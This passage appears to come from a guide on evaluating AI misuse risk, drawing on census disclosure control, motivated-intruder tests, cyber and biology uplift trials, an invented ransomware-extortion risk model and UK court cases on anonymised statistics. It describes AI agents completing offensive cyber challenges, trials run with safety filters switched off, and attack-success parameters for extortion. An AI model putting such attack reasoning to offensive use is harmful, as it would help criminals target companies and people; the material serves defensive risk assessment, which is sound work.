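Dale and Elliot concluded that the 1991 calculation had underestimated how hard it is to match records correctly. The experiment supports this, but two of the steps that follow it are weaker. The 55% figure counts 1,856 people with missing answers as having changed. Among people with complete answers, 67.6% stayed the same, and using that figure raises the result to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Ageing also gives no protection against an intruder who collected information at the time of the census, as Dale and Elliot acknowledge. Without the ageing factor, the result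 is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, higher than the original estimate.

The calculation also combines figures for two different intruders. The 4.8% is for one who matches on seven characteristics, and the 32% is for one who matches on 18. Using 18 for both figures would increase the product because more people would be unique, and using seven for both would increase it because there would be fewer discrepancies.

### The factor nobody measured

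If an intruder tried to identify everyone in Britain, about 55 million people, the expected number of identifications would depend mostly on the chance of verification.

| Chance of verifying a match | Identifications, original figures | Identifications, revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 132 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 1,320 | 950 |
| 1 (no verification needed) | 13,200 | 9,500 |

The fourth factor, which nobody measured, can change the answer a thousandfold, while months of work on the second and third factors changed it from 13 to 10.

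Dale and Elliot kept 0.001 because no complete population register was available to an intruder, and commercial databases were incomplete, inaccurate and not designed to keep old information. This is a good reason to think the owner of a database could not verify matches. Without verification, the 13,200 correct matches would be mixed with many more wrong ones, and adding all the matches would spoil the database.

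This reason is weak if the intruder is a journalist who wants to discredit the census and can publish an unverified match. Dale and Elliot concede this point but keep the factor so their result can be compared with the original. The journalist could also check a match by telephoning the person instead of using a register, as reporters did with the AOL user.

The average also obscures people whose records need almost no verification. In the Statistics Netherlands volume, Elliot and Dale note that common knowledge can replace verification when a combination of characteristics is obviously rare, as with a 16-year-old widow. For these people, the fourth factor is close to 1.

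A journalist who starts with an unusual record in the file can also improve the other odds. The journalist already knows that the record's owner is in the sample, so the first factor becomes 1, and the second factor rises as well. Dale and Elliot found that, in one large local authority, about 6% of the records that were unique on five characteristics in a 2% sample were also unique in their area's population of about 120,000. Skinner and Elliot point out that even this kind of figure understates the risk, because an intruder who finds a record that matches only two people still has an even chance of picking the right one.

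The calculation is more reliable for comparing releases. Dale and Elliot estimated that a 3% sample with areas as small as 60,000 people would raise the risk to 3.62 × 10⁻⁷, about twice their figure for the 1991 file. That ratio is the same whether the chance of verification is 0.001 or 0.1, provided the new design doesn't make verification easier. Similarly, an AI developer can be more confident in the ratio of two models' risks than in either model's absolute risk.

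### Whether poor odds deter attackers

All these figures assume that someone makes an attempt. Marsh and colleagues expected few attempts because the odds of success were so poor, and ten years later Dale and Elliot knew of none. The poor odds may have deterred people, but perhaps nobody wanted the information, or somebody tried and kept quiet.

The contract may also have deterred people. Marsh, in *Hands on the Census*, explains that users would have to promise not to identify anyone or claim to have done so, and that the data would be withdrawn if someone broke this promise. She thought this would probably deter academics, who could no longer publish research based on the files after a withdrawal. But someone who wanted to discredit the census would consider the withdrawal a success.

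The argument about odds works best for attackers who want money. If an attempt costs c and a success is worth g, an attempt with a probability of success p is worthwhile when:

p × g > c

Suppose an attempt costs $2,000, including the risk of arrest, and a success brings in $50,000. The attacker needs a chance of success above 4% to profit on average. A model that raises the chance from 2% to 6% would therefore make the attempt profitable.

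Other attackers have different costs, so more of them will find the crime worthwhile as p rises. If 100 attackers make one attempt each when p is 2%, and 300 do so when p is 6%, the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 18. The uplift ratio is 3, but the harm is nine times as great. More generally, if the number of attempts rises in proportion to p, the harm rises with the square of p.

A model can also increase the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed, by reducing c. If both groups in an uplift trial succeed equally often but the group with the model needs a tenth of the effort, the success rates show no uplift, even though criminals with the model could make many more attempts. Evaluators should therefore record the time and money participants spend, even on tasks with equal success rates.

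Nobody can predict the increase precisely. Many attackers don't know their odds, and some will try because they overestimate the model. Companies may improve their defences after a wave of attacks. As the Fragile Families organisers recognised, better odds can also discourage an attacker who wants to demonstrate something difficult. But for attackers who want money, an evaluator should expect more attempts as the chance of success rises, unless there is evidence against it.

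### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Most serious attacks need several steps to succeed. The chance that all of them do is:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

The probability of each step should be estimated given success at the earlier steps, because success at one step is evidence about the next. For example, half of all companies might have weak defences, where an attacker succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, and half might have strong defences, where the figure is 20%. The average for each step is 55%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. The true chance of succeeding at all three steps is the average of 0.9³ and 0.2³, or about 37%.

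The simple product is too low because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably attacking a weakly defended company. The chance of success rises from 55% at the first step to 77% at the second, given success at the first, and 87% at the third, given success at both. Skill has the same effect, since an attacker who is good at one step is often good at the others. An evaluator who tests each step separately on a fresh group of participants and multiplies the results will usually get an estimate that is too low.

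The census factors also depend on each other, in ways that bias their simple product in opposite directions. Dale and Elliot found that the census office had corrected or filled in more answers for people from ethnic minorities, who are also more likely to be unique. This biases the product upward. However, the most unusual people are both unique and easy to verify, which biases it downward.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for the steps that are hardest for attackers. Under the formula, help with those steps can raise the attack's chance of success the most. If an attack's two steps have success chances of 90% and 10%, the attack succeeds 9% of the time. A model that makes the easy step certain raises the attack's chance of success only to 10%, but a model that raises the hard step's chance to 50% raises the attack's to 45%.

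Dependence also affects repeated attempts. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the 2% is instead an average over two equally likely situations, one in which the attacker's method never works and one in which it works 4% of the time, the chance of at least one success is only about 44%.

Ignoring dependence can thus lead an evaluator to underestimate the chance of completing a chain of steps and overestimate the chance of succeeding at least once in a series of attempts. These errors may not cancel out, so the evaluator should run some attacks from start to finish and let some participants try repeatedly.

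### A published model of cyber risk

Few researchers have tried to calculate the harm from AI misuse in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts only a small number of publications that provide methods. The most detailed application comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimated the annual damage from each as:

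number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their model thus includes the number of attempts, which the census calculation left out. In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people lock the files of small and medium-sized companies, steal data, and demand a ransom of around $100,000.

To estimate how many such groups would exist without AI, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 customers of the main ransomware suppliers and assumed that roughly 200 were groups of the right size. They estimated that 40% of these groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both lock files and steal data, and 29% of those that do both break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40. Like the census calculation, this one multiplies shares from different sources as though they were independent. Murray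 and colleagues also estimated that each group makes between 75 and 500 attempts a year, most likely 200.

Nine security experts then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a certain difficulty. They discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer combined the answers by drawing a random value for each input from an expert's range, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains that this shows how much the outcomes could vary, which a single best guess would not.

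The human experts had time to assess only one scenario, a ransomware attack, so Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five different experts for the other eight. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities.

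The best AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The method calculates the average of an estimate with limits a and b and most likely value m as (a + 4m + b)/6. If the limits are 1 and 40 and the most likely value is 10, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, which lowers the calculated risk by about a quarter.

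Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The AI models they considered are out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. Their estimates for a model that solves every problem in both their tests probably fit current models better. Those estimates are significantly higher, but the human experts were less certain about them.

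The calculation omits improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), separated the chance of getting access to a capability from the chance of success with it. A developer that relies on safeguards needs this separation, because safeguards reduce the chance of access, and an uplift trial without safeguards measures only the chance of success.

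### The extortion group's chances

The evaluator can now calculate how many companies might pay groups like the two extortionists in a year. Every number in the table is invented. The second column covers the case where the new model has no effect, and the fourth covers the largest effect the evaluator considers plausible.

| Input | No effect | Best guess | Largest effect | Payments a year if only this input changes |
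|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such groups | 40 | 100 | 500 | 7 to 90 |
| Companies each group attacks in a year | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 to 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 8% | 20% | 50% | 7 to 45 |
| Chance of finding damaging data, once inside | 50% | 60% | 80% | 15 to 24 |
| Chance that the company pays, once it sees the data | 20% | 25% | 40% | 14 to 29 |

The best guesses give 100 × 6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 18 payments a year, compared with about 1.3 if the model has no effect. If every input took its highest value, there would be 800 payments a year. The last column shows the result of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their best guesses.

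The inputs are multiplied together, so the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values has the most influence on the result. Here that is the number of groups, whose highest value is 12.5 times its lowest. The chance of breaking in comes second, with a ratio of about 6. Different ranges could change this order, so the evaluator should spend the most effort on justifying the widest ones.

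The trial can estimate only the last three rows. According to the best guesses, the model raises the chance of payment per attack from 0.8% to 3%, an uplift ratio of 3.75. But payments rise 14-fold, because there are also more groups and each attacks more companies. Police reports and the accounts that developers ban could help narrow the range for the number of groups, although both miss criminals who don't get caught.

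The table leaves out whether the two can spend the money without being traced, because a company that has paid is harmed either way. That question affects whether they would try, so it belongs in an estimate of the number of groups. The table also leaves out bluffs, which need a separate calculation without the break-in. Even if only 1% of companies paid, a group that used the model to send convincing threats to 500 companies could expect five payments, compared with 0.3 from ten break-ins at 3% each.

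## Testing the assumptions with people in the attacker's role

The estimate of 18 payments a year to extortion groups rests on invented numbers. The evaluator can replace some of them by recruiting people to play the two extortionists and counting how often they succeed. Statistical offices do the same in intruder tests. Either count is informative only if the recruits resemble real attackers, and they differ in several ways, including that they obey the law and stop after a few hours.

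### Census staff as intruders

Britain's Office for National Statistics ran an intruder test before it published detailed tables from the 2011 census. Like the US Census Bureau in 2010, it had swapped some households' records between areas, favouring the households that were easiest to recognise. Tudor and colleagues ran the test to find out how often people who thought they had recognised someone would be right.

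Only people with security clearance could see the unpublished tables, so all 18 recruits were staff or contractors. They ranged from administrative officers to directors, and only two had much experience of disclosure control. Many hesitated at first because they were busy, but later people began to volunteer because they enjoyed looking up their own neighbourhoods.

Each recruit chose an area and worked for about three and a half hours with 89 tables on one laptop and the web on another. They could spend up to £50, for example on websites that sell people's addresses and ages. For each claim, they recorded a name, an address, the table cell and how confident they were. The organisers checked each claim against the original census form. They counted a claim as wrong if the office had swapped a similar household into the area.

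The recruits made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were correct.

| Stated confidence | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| 0–19% | 0% |

Each row covers few claims, so the most confident claims may have been less accurate than the next group only by chance. Still, recruits who felt certain were wrong slightly more often than right. Swapping caused some errors, and others occurred because recruits misread tables or forgot what they had put on their own forms. Recruits' claims about themselves or their families were correct 61% of the time, compared with 36% for claims about neighbours.

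Only one claim started from information on the internet rather than personal knowledge, and it was wrong. Tudor and colleagues concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify anyone without knowing something about them personally. The test supports this only weakly, because even if all 18 recruits had spent their whole session trying to identify strangers and failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 15% per session, at 95% confidence.

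The office considered the result a success because it had wanted most claims to be wrong. That standard suits an intruder who needs to be right, but not a journalist who can ask a volunteer to help. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case involving UK Biobank, a large health study. According to UK Biobank, a participant gave journalists personal details, which they used to find her record.

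### Intruders the census staff could not represent

The staff knew how the census worked, which probably made their claims more accurate than an outsider's. Their motive was weaker, though. They were curious about their neighbours, but they gained nothing from a correct match and had no wish to embarrass their employer.

The testers also had only one afternoon, and they looked people up one at a time. The office had decided to consider only public information, so nobody acted as a company with a database of millions of customers. The office also left out many tables that resembled others in the set, which made it harder to learn anything by subtracting one table from another. The test therefore provides little evidence about reconstruction attacks like the one on the 2010 US census.

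Later British tests relaxed some of these limits. In a test of the 2021 census, which d'Entremont and colleagues summarise, 30 staff had three weeks but had to fit the work around their jobs. They made 81 claims, 59 of them about family and friends, and 49% of the 81 were correct. The extra time hardly changed the accuracy, presumably because the recruits used the same method as before.

In another test, Elliot, Mackey and others played an intruder who already knows that certain people answered a government survey. They chose 50 respondents at random from the Labour Force Survey, searched the web for about three hours per person, and spent several more hours on those who were easiest to find. They correctly matched six of the 50 using free sources, and 12 after buying commercial data. These figures are not comparable with the census results, because survey records are easier to attack than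 swapped tables. But the number of matches doubled when the researchers could buy data, so an office that prohibits its recruits from buying it may greatly underestimate the risk.

### The 2026 test of Google search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must protect the people who made the searches. Alphabet has to remove account details and the time of day, delete searches that contain rare names or terms, give only a broad location, and link no more than three related searches by the same person.

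d'Entremont and colleagues tested these rules between 19 October and 9 November 2026 on six months of data from six countries. Their six-person team was independent of Alphabet, which paid for the study, supplied the data and checked the matches but did not choose the methods. Alphabet had earlier reported that its own testers identified several people in under two hours under a draft of the rules. It therefore presumably had more to gain from a high figure than from the low one the team found.

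The team played an analyst at a rival search engine. They took names from public sources such as conference programmes and race listings, then added each person's employer, home town, languages and travel dates. An AI model looked through the data for matching searches. For example, a speaker at a conference abroad might look up the library in their small home town or log in to their employer's website.

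| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Suspected match | 1,972 |
| Correct | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear | 761 |

The team identified 93 of 98,501 people, or 0.094%. Matches were often unclear because the person had not signed in, so Alphabet had no name to check. If all the unclear matches were correct, the figure would be 0.867%.

### How the researchers set the threshold

Before the test, d'Entremont and colleagues calculated that a rate above 0.47% would be too high. The calculation has four steps:

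1. They started with 5%, the strictest limit they found in standards for sensitive data that are not public.
2. They reduced it to about 1%, because a real test misses some matches. They assumed that errors in the data spoil 10% of matches and that testers can verify only 23% of the rest: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.23 ≈ 0.01.
3. They assumed a 30% chance that a recipient attacks the data deliberately and a 12.6% chance of a data breach. If V is the share of people an attack would identify, the risk stays within the limit when 1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01. This gives a maximum V of 2.35%.
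4. They assumed that five teams attack the data and find mostly different people, so each team may identify about 2.35% ÷ 5 = 0.47%.

The result of 0.094% is a fifth of the threshold. By the same calculation, 25 teams that each identified 0.094% would together reach 2.35%, so the risk would be too high with more than 25 teams. d'Entremont and colleagues consider that many independent teams unlikely but not implausible. A "team" means six people who spent 283 hours in total, much of it on planning. As AI agents take over more of this work, a single company could make as many attempts as 25 teams, although repeating the same method would mostly find the same people.

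Although 0.867% exceeds the threshold, the comparison is misleading because the second step already lowers the threshold to allow for matches that nobody can verify. Counting all the unclear matches as correct makes that allowance unnecessary, and without it the threshold is about 2%. The true rate is more likely about 0.15%, assuming the unclear matches were correct as often as the ones Alphabet could check.

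The 30% chance of an attack is more doubtful. It is a conventional value from earlier guidance, and nobody has measured it for search companies. Raising it to 50% lowers the threshold to 0.32%, which is still well above the result.

A low rate can also produce many victims. Each correct match took about three hours of work, which cost €105, and the team found more people per target after it stopped reviewing the AI model's suggestions by hand. An attacker who started with a million similar names might identify about 940 people. Those people would be among some 20,000 suspected matches, and the attacker could not ask Alphabet which were right. That would be a problem for a blackmailer who needs the right person, but not for someone who wants to discredit Alphabet.

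The team differed from a real recipient in ways that bias the result in both directions. Its ethics board forbade it to target friends and relatives, who accounted for most of the claims in the 2021 census test. The team also contacted nobody, created no accounts, and had no search logs or advertising data of its own, which a rival search engine would have. These limits make the risk look too low. The risk for the average person looks too high, however, because the team broke no contract by trying and chose people with unusually detailed public profiles.

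### Three uplift trials

Unlike these intruder tests, uplift trials have a control group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyberattack trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology questions on a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) covers laboratory work.

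| | Cyberattacks | Biology on a computer | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157, from novices to technically skilled people | 57 biology novices | 153 people with little laboratory experience |
| Time | Eight hours, September 2025 to January 2026 | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions, June to August 2025 |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | The leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the time |
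| Control group | No AI | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | No statistically significant uplift in completed attacks | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% | 5.2% completed the main tasks with models, 6.6% without |

Developers have since surpassed all of these models.

### The cyber trial and its repetition with agents

RAND's participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several steps. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Novices who finished with AI were also 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it. Aguirre and colleagues treat these results as limited evidence because the differences could have arisen by chance. The trial's 157 participants were divided by skill and by access to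 AI, so each group was small.

The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or encouragement to continue. If encouragement explains much of it, the uplift would be smaller for an attacker who is already determined.

Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial is therefore more representative of an ordinary customer than of someone who has a model without safeguards.

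The models used in the trial were out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. Using versions of Claude available in April, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only when it got stuck.

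No novice took part in the repetition, so it doesn't measure uplift. But it shows that the participants' failures had depended heavily on the models they were given and on having to use them as chatbots. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports that models got further on simulated networks when they had a larger computing budget, and that there was no sign of a limit to these gains.

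Since human trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running further trials only as occasional checks. In RAND's case, though, a formula based on trials of people using chatbots might not have predicted what happened when agents could do the whole task. Developers should therefore run a new human trial when the way people use models changes, even if benchmark scores have risen only gradually.

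### The trial of biology questions

The second trial's figure of "four times more accurate" is easy to misread because it is an odds ratio (4.16). Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the uplift ratio as Vaccaro and colleagues define it is closer to 3.4, which is still large. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

Ten people without a science background answered all the questions in six of the eight tests, working in turn with and without models. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability between the groups, but the result depends on the habits of ten people. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each.

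The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On one test of molecular biology, they scored 49% by themselves, while novices with models scored 25%. Participants who copied a good model's answers might have done better than those who tried to improve on them. Most of the people who answered written questions earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers. This gave the control group little reason to cheat, but it also left these participants without a financial reason to get the answers right. An attacker who needs the right answer would probably take more care to find out which model to trust.

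Models provided no uplift on one long virology task, where the group using them scored 53% and the control group 58%. The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper they needed, so a model could not help by finding it. An attacker without that paper might have gained more from the models.

### The laboratory trial

The third trial tested whether novices could do the physical work. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Most were undergraduates, half of them studied biology or a related field, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers had switched off the models' safety filters.

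Four of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. The tasks were so hard that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect it about two times in three.

Partial progress was more informative. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore not have helped at all, but a five-fold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, is very unlikely for these people and models.

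The trial also bears on the claim that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. Growing cells takes sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices without a model still succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video may have partly replaced the mentor. Far fewer novices succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus, and the models often made mistakes when choosing DNA sequences and materials. Better models could remove that obstacle even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

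Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and the participants may have used the 2025 models poorly. All participants received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded a photograph for one to examine.

### How participants differ from attackers

RAND's participants represent less skilled hackers, and the participants in the biology trials represent untrained people who want to misuse biology. Zhang's six attributes make it easy to compare the participants' knowledge and resources with those of such attackers, but the attributes leave out motive and willingness to break rules. Each difference between participants and attackers can affect the success rates and the measured uplift differently.

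| Difference from the attacker | Example | Effect on success rates | Effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker motive | Hourly pay without a reward for correct answers | Too low | Could go either way |
| Less time | Eight hours in the cyber trial | Too low | Too high if the control group would catch up; too low if almost nobody finishes |
| No team | No outside help in the laboratory trial | Too low | Probably too high |
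| Less skill with AI | Four hours of training in the laboratory trial | Too low with the model | Too low |
| Obedience to rules | No theft, deception or hired experts | Too low | Too high if breaking a rule could replace the model's help |
| Help from the organisers | A fully equipped laboratory | Too high | Too low if the model could have helped to set one up |

The effect of motive is the hardest to predict. Someone who doesn't care much about the result may give up quickly without a model but still paste the question into one, which exaggerates the uplift. But they may also accept the model's first answer when a determined attacker would question it and try again, which understates the uplift.

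Short trials can mislead in two ways. If a model only makes people faster, a time limit can make it seem that they could not have done the task without the model. If the task is so hard that both groups fail, as with RAND's harder attacks, the trial shows no uplift even if the model brought people much closer to success. Recording how far participants got, as Hong and colleagues did, reduces the second problem.

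Participants in the laboratory trial could not ask anyone for advice, send messages or study at home. A real group could do all three, and a knowledgeable friend can provide some of the same help as a model. A trial of isolated people therefore tends to overstate how much a model would help a group and understate what the group can do.

Most of these differences make participants weaker than the attacker, so their failures are weak evidence of safety. Nobody knows how much each difference biases the results. Evaluators could measure some of these effects by varying one condition at a time, for example by offering only half of the participants a bonus for success.

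### Recruiting the extortion group

The two extortionists work together, so the evaluator should recruit pairs and assign both members of each pair to the same group. This makes the trial more expensive because each result requires two people. Suppose a pair breaks into a company 8% of the time without the new model and 20% of the time with it, as in the earlier estimate. If each pair attacks one company, the evaluator needs about 130 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require nearly 800 people.

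The specification lets the pair move on to other companies, which makes the trial both cheaper and more realistic. If each pair attacks six companies and the attempts are independent, its chance of breaking into at least one is 39% without the model and 74% with it. About 30 pairs per group, or 180 people in total, would then be enough. Attempts by the same pair are unlikely to be fully independent, so the evaluator should recruit somewhat more people.

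The following checklist covers the choices that the earlier entries leave open.

| Check | Entry for the extortion trial |
|---|---|
| Do participants match the attacker's skills? | Test their knowledge of networks and AI; do not rely on their qualifications |
| Do they work as the attacker would? | Recruit pairs who already know each other |
| Do they care about succeeding? | Pay by the hour, plus a large bonus each time a simulated company pays |
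| How much does the bonus matter? | Offer some pairs in every group only the hourly pay |
| Can they use the model well? | Let them practise with AI agents on a harmless task until one member of each pair meets the specification |
| Do they have enough time? | Allow 100 hours each, including study at home on accounts that the evaluator can monitor |
| Which rules may they break? | Let them lie, bluff and buy stolen passwords within the simulation, and forbid any contact with real companies |
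| Could the control group cheat? | Block the new model on its devices and ask about its use afterwards, with no penalty for admitting it |
| Do people still add anything? | Run the model alone on the same networks |
| Is the model still current? | Repeat the model-only runs with the newest model before publishing |

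## Recording, defending and revising the specification

An evaluator needs evidence for the choices in a specification because other people will challenge those choices. Britain's Department of Health had little evidence for its assumptions about intruders when campaigners challenged them, and it lost in the High Court in 2011.

### The ProLife Alliance case

Official statistics for the years up to 2002 gave the number of late abortions for each kind of fetal abnormality, even when there were only one or two. The department then took over publication and began withholding counts below ten. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, asked for the 2003 figures at the earlier level of detail.

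Cranston's 2011 judgment in *Department of Health v Information Commissioner* describes two incidents that had made the department cautious. In the first, a clergywoman asked the police to investigate a late abortion, recorded in the 2001 figures, for a cleft lip or palate. A police press release revealed which force would handle the case, a local newspaper named the town, and eventually someone named a doctor, who then suffered a campaign of abuse. The department's witnesses accepted that nobody knew whether a leak or a process of elimination had exposed him. Hafner and colleagues probably mean this case when they cite campaigners working out a doctor's identity from statistics, but the evidence in court was less clear.

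In the second incident, a girl's friend told a journalist that the girl had had an abortion at nine, and the journalist found one patient of that age in the figures for 2000. The department checked and found that the patient was 19, so the journalist had matched a real name to an error in the data.

The tribunal that first heard the case found that neither incident showed anyone identifying a person from statistics. It called the limit of ten the department's "comfort threshold" and said the limit had no statistical basis. No witness could name a method or a public source that would help an intruder pick out one patient from national figures covering 14.1 million women of childbearing age.

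The department replied that exposure would be so "ghastly" for a patient that it should take no risk. Cranston upheld the tribunal's view that these consequences matter only if someone can identify the patient. The department could do so from its own forms, but he held that the test was whether the public could. He also considered the risk only partly a statistical question. It also depends on whether campaigners and reporters would look for patients and what else they could find, which a tribunal can judge as well as a statistician.

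The court could overturn the tribunal only for an error of law, so it did not decide whether the figures were safe. Neither side had tested them. The department relied on a threshold, and the tribunal relied partly on the absence of past identifications. A few people trying for a week to identify a patient would have provided better evidence than either. Tudor and colleagues say that the department's lack of practical evidence was key to its defeat. In 2012 the UK's data protection regulator cited the case when it recommended testing data against a motivated intruder, and the Office for National Statistics tested its census tables this way.

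### The Spivack case

A later case shows that practical evidence may still not be enough. Since 2013, Mr Spivack had regularly obtained lists of the pharmacies that dispensed Stiripentol, an epilepsy drug for children. In 2019 the NHS Business Services Authority withheld the name and location of almost every pharmacy, because each had supplied fewer than five items. In *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack*, the judge (Jacobs, 2021) considered four kinds of intruder: someone selling cannabis-based medicine to patients, a researcher, a lobbyist or journalist, and a relative who wanted to know what a patient was taking.

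The authority's statistician, unlike anyone in the abortion case, combined the withheld figures with outside information and found likely matches with real people. But he accepted that he could not be certain of any match, because a person might be having private treatment, taking a different drug or getting medicine from a hospital. Jacobs called this evidence "fatal" to the authority's case. The law considers only the means that an intruder is reasonably likely to use, but those means must identify an actual person. 5 Essex Chambers' *De-anonymisation* (2021) describes this requirement as a binary test with no room for likelihood.

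A binary test suits a court that has to decide whether a law applies, but it doesn't account for intruders who don't need certainty. The seller of cannabis-based medicine could profit from writing to ten likely families even if only six had a child on the drug. AI evaluators should not adopt the same standard, because they cannot carry out a real attack, so they can never show that one would certainly succeed. They should report a probability and say what the attacker would lose by guessing wrong.

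The same small count can also be safe in one release and risky in another. The regulator had ordered the release of the national abortion figures. Slaughter and May's *The return of the determined intruder* describes a case in which the regulator instead defended a single NHS trust that withheld its yearly numbers of babies born with Down's syndrome. The trust had fewer than five such births a year, and the regulator argued that information from schools or social media could identify the children. Evidence for one specification therefore doesn't automatically support another with a different release or different outside information.

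### What "no known breach" shows

Statistical offices often defend a release by pointing out that nobody has reported a breach. Dale and Elliot said this about the 1991 census samples, which researchers had used heavily. They added that they knew of no attempt to identify anyone, in Britain or in other countries that release such files.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the office is to hear of a successful breach. If breaches occur independently and the office learns of a share *d* of the successful ones, hearing of none means with 95% confidence that the expected number of successful breaches is below about 3/*d*. The values of *d* below are invented.

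| Attacker | Chance that the office hears of a success | Expected successes could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist who publishes the story | 90% | 3 |
| A neighbour who gossips | 10% | 30 |
| A company that adds the information to its database | 1% | 300 |

The defence is therefore good evidence only about attackers who want publicity. Users of the 1991 files had to give a legally binding promise not to identify anyone, so a user who broke it had a reason to keep quiet. Victims might never find out how a company had learned something about them. Dale and Elliot's own matching experiment, in which only 6 of 219 apparent matches were correct, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a breach.

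A record of no known successful attacks also reflects only the methods that people have tried so far. The US Census Bureau's 2010 tables had been public for years before its researchers reconstructed individual records from them.

A developer that hosts its model can look for misuse and estimate *d* by having testers imitate attackers on ordinary accounts. If the monitoring team catches 12 of 20 testers, it probably catches roughly half of real attackers who behave the same way. A developer that publishes weights cannot watch how people use them and would hear of misuse only if someone traced the harm back to the model, so the lack of known misuse is hardly evidence that none has occurred.

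### What to publish and what to withhold

Some protections work only while part of the method stays secret. The Office for National Statistics did not reveal what share of households it had swapped in the 2011 census. If it had announced a rate of 5%, for example, an intruder would have known that a person who appeared in a table was probably really there. Staff who played intruders still judged from the tables that the rate was low. With differential privacy, an office can publish the exact method and amount of noise without reducing the protection.

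The office also withheld the exact number of claims its recruits made at each confidence level, to protect confidential information. Readers therefore cannot calculate a margin of error for the percentages.

AI developers give two reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Secrecy protects the public in the first case but mainly protects the company in the second. Readers who cannot see what is missing cannot tell which reason applied.

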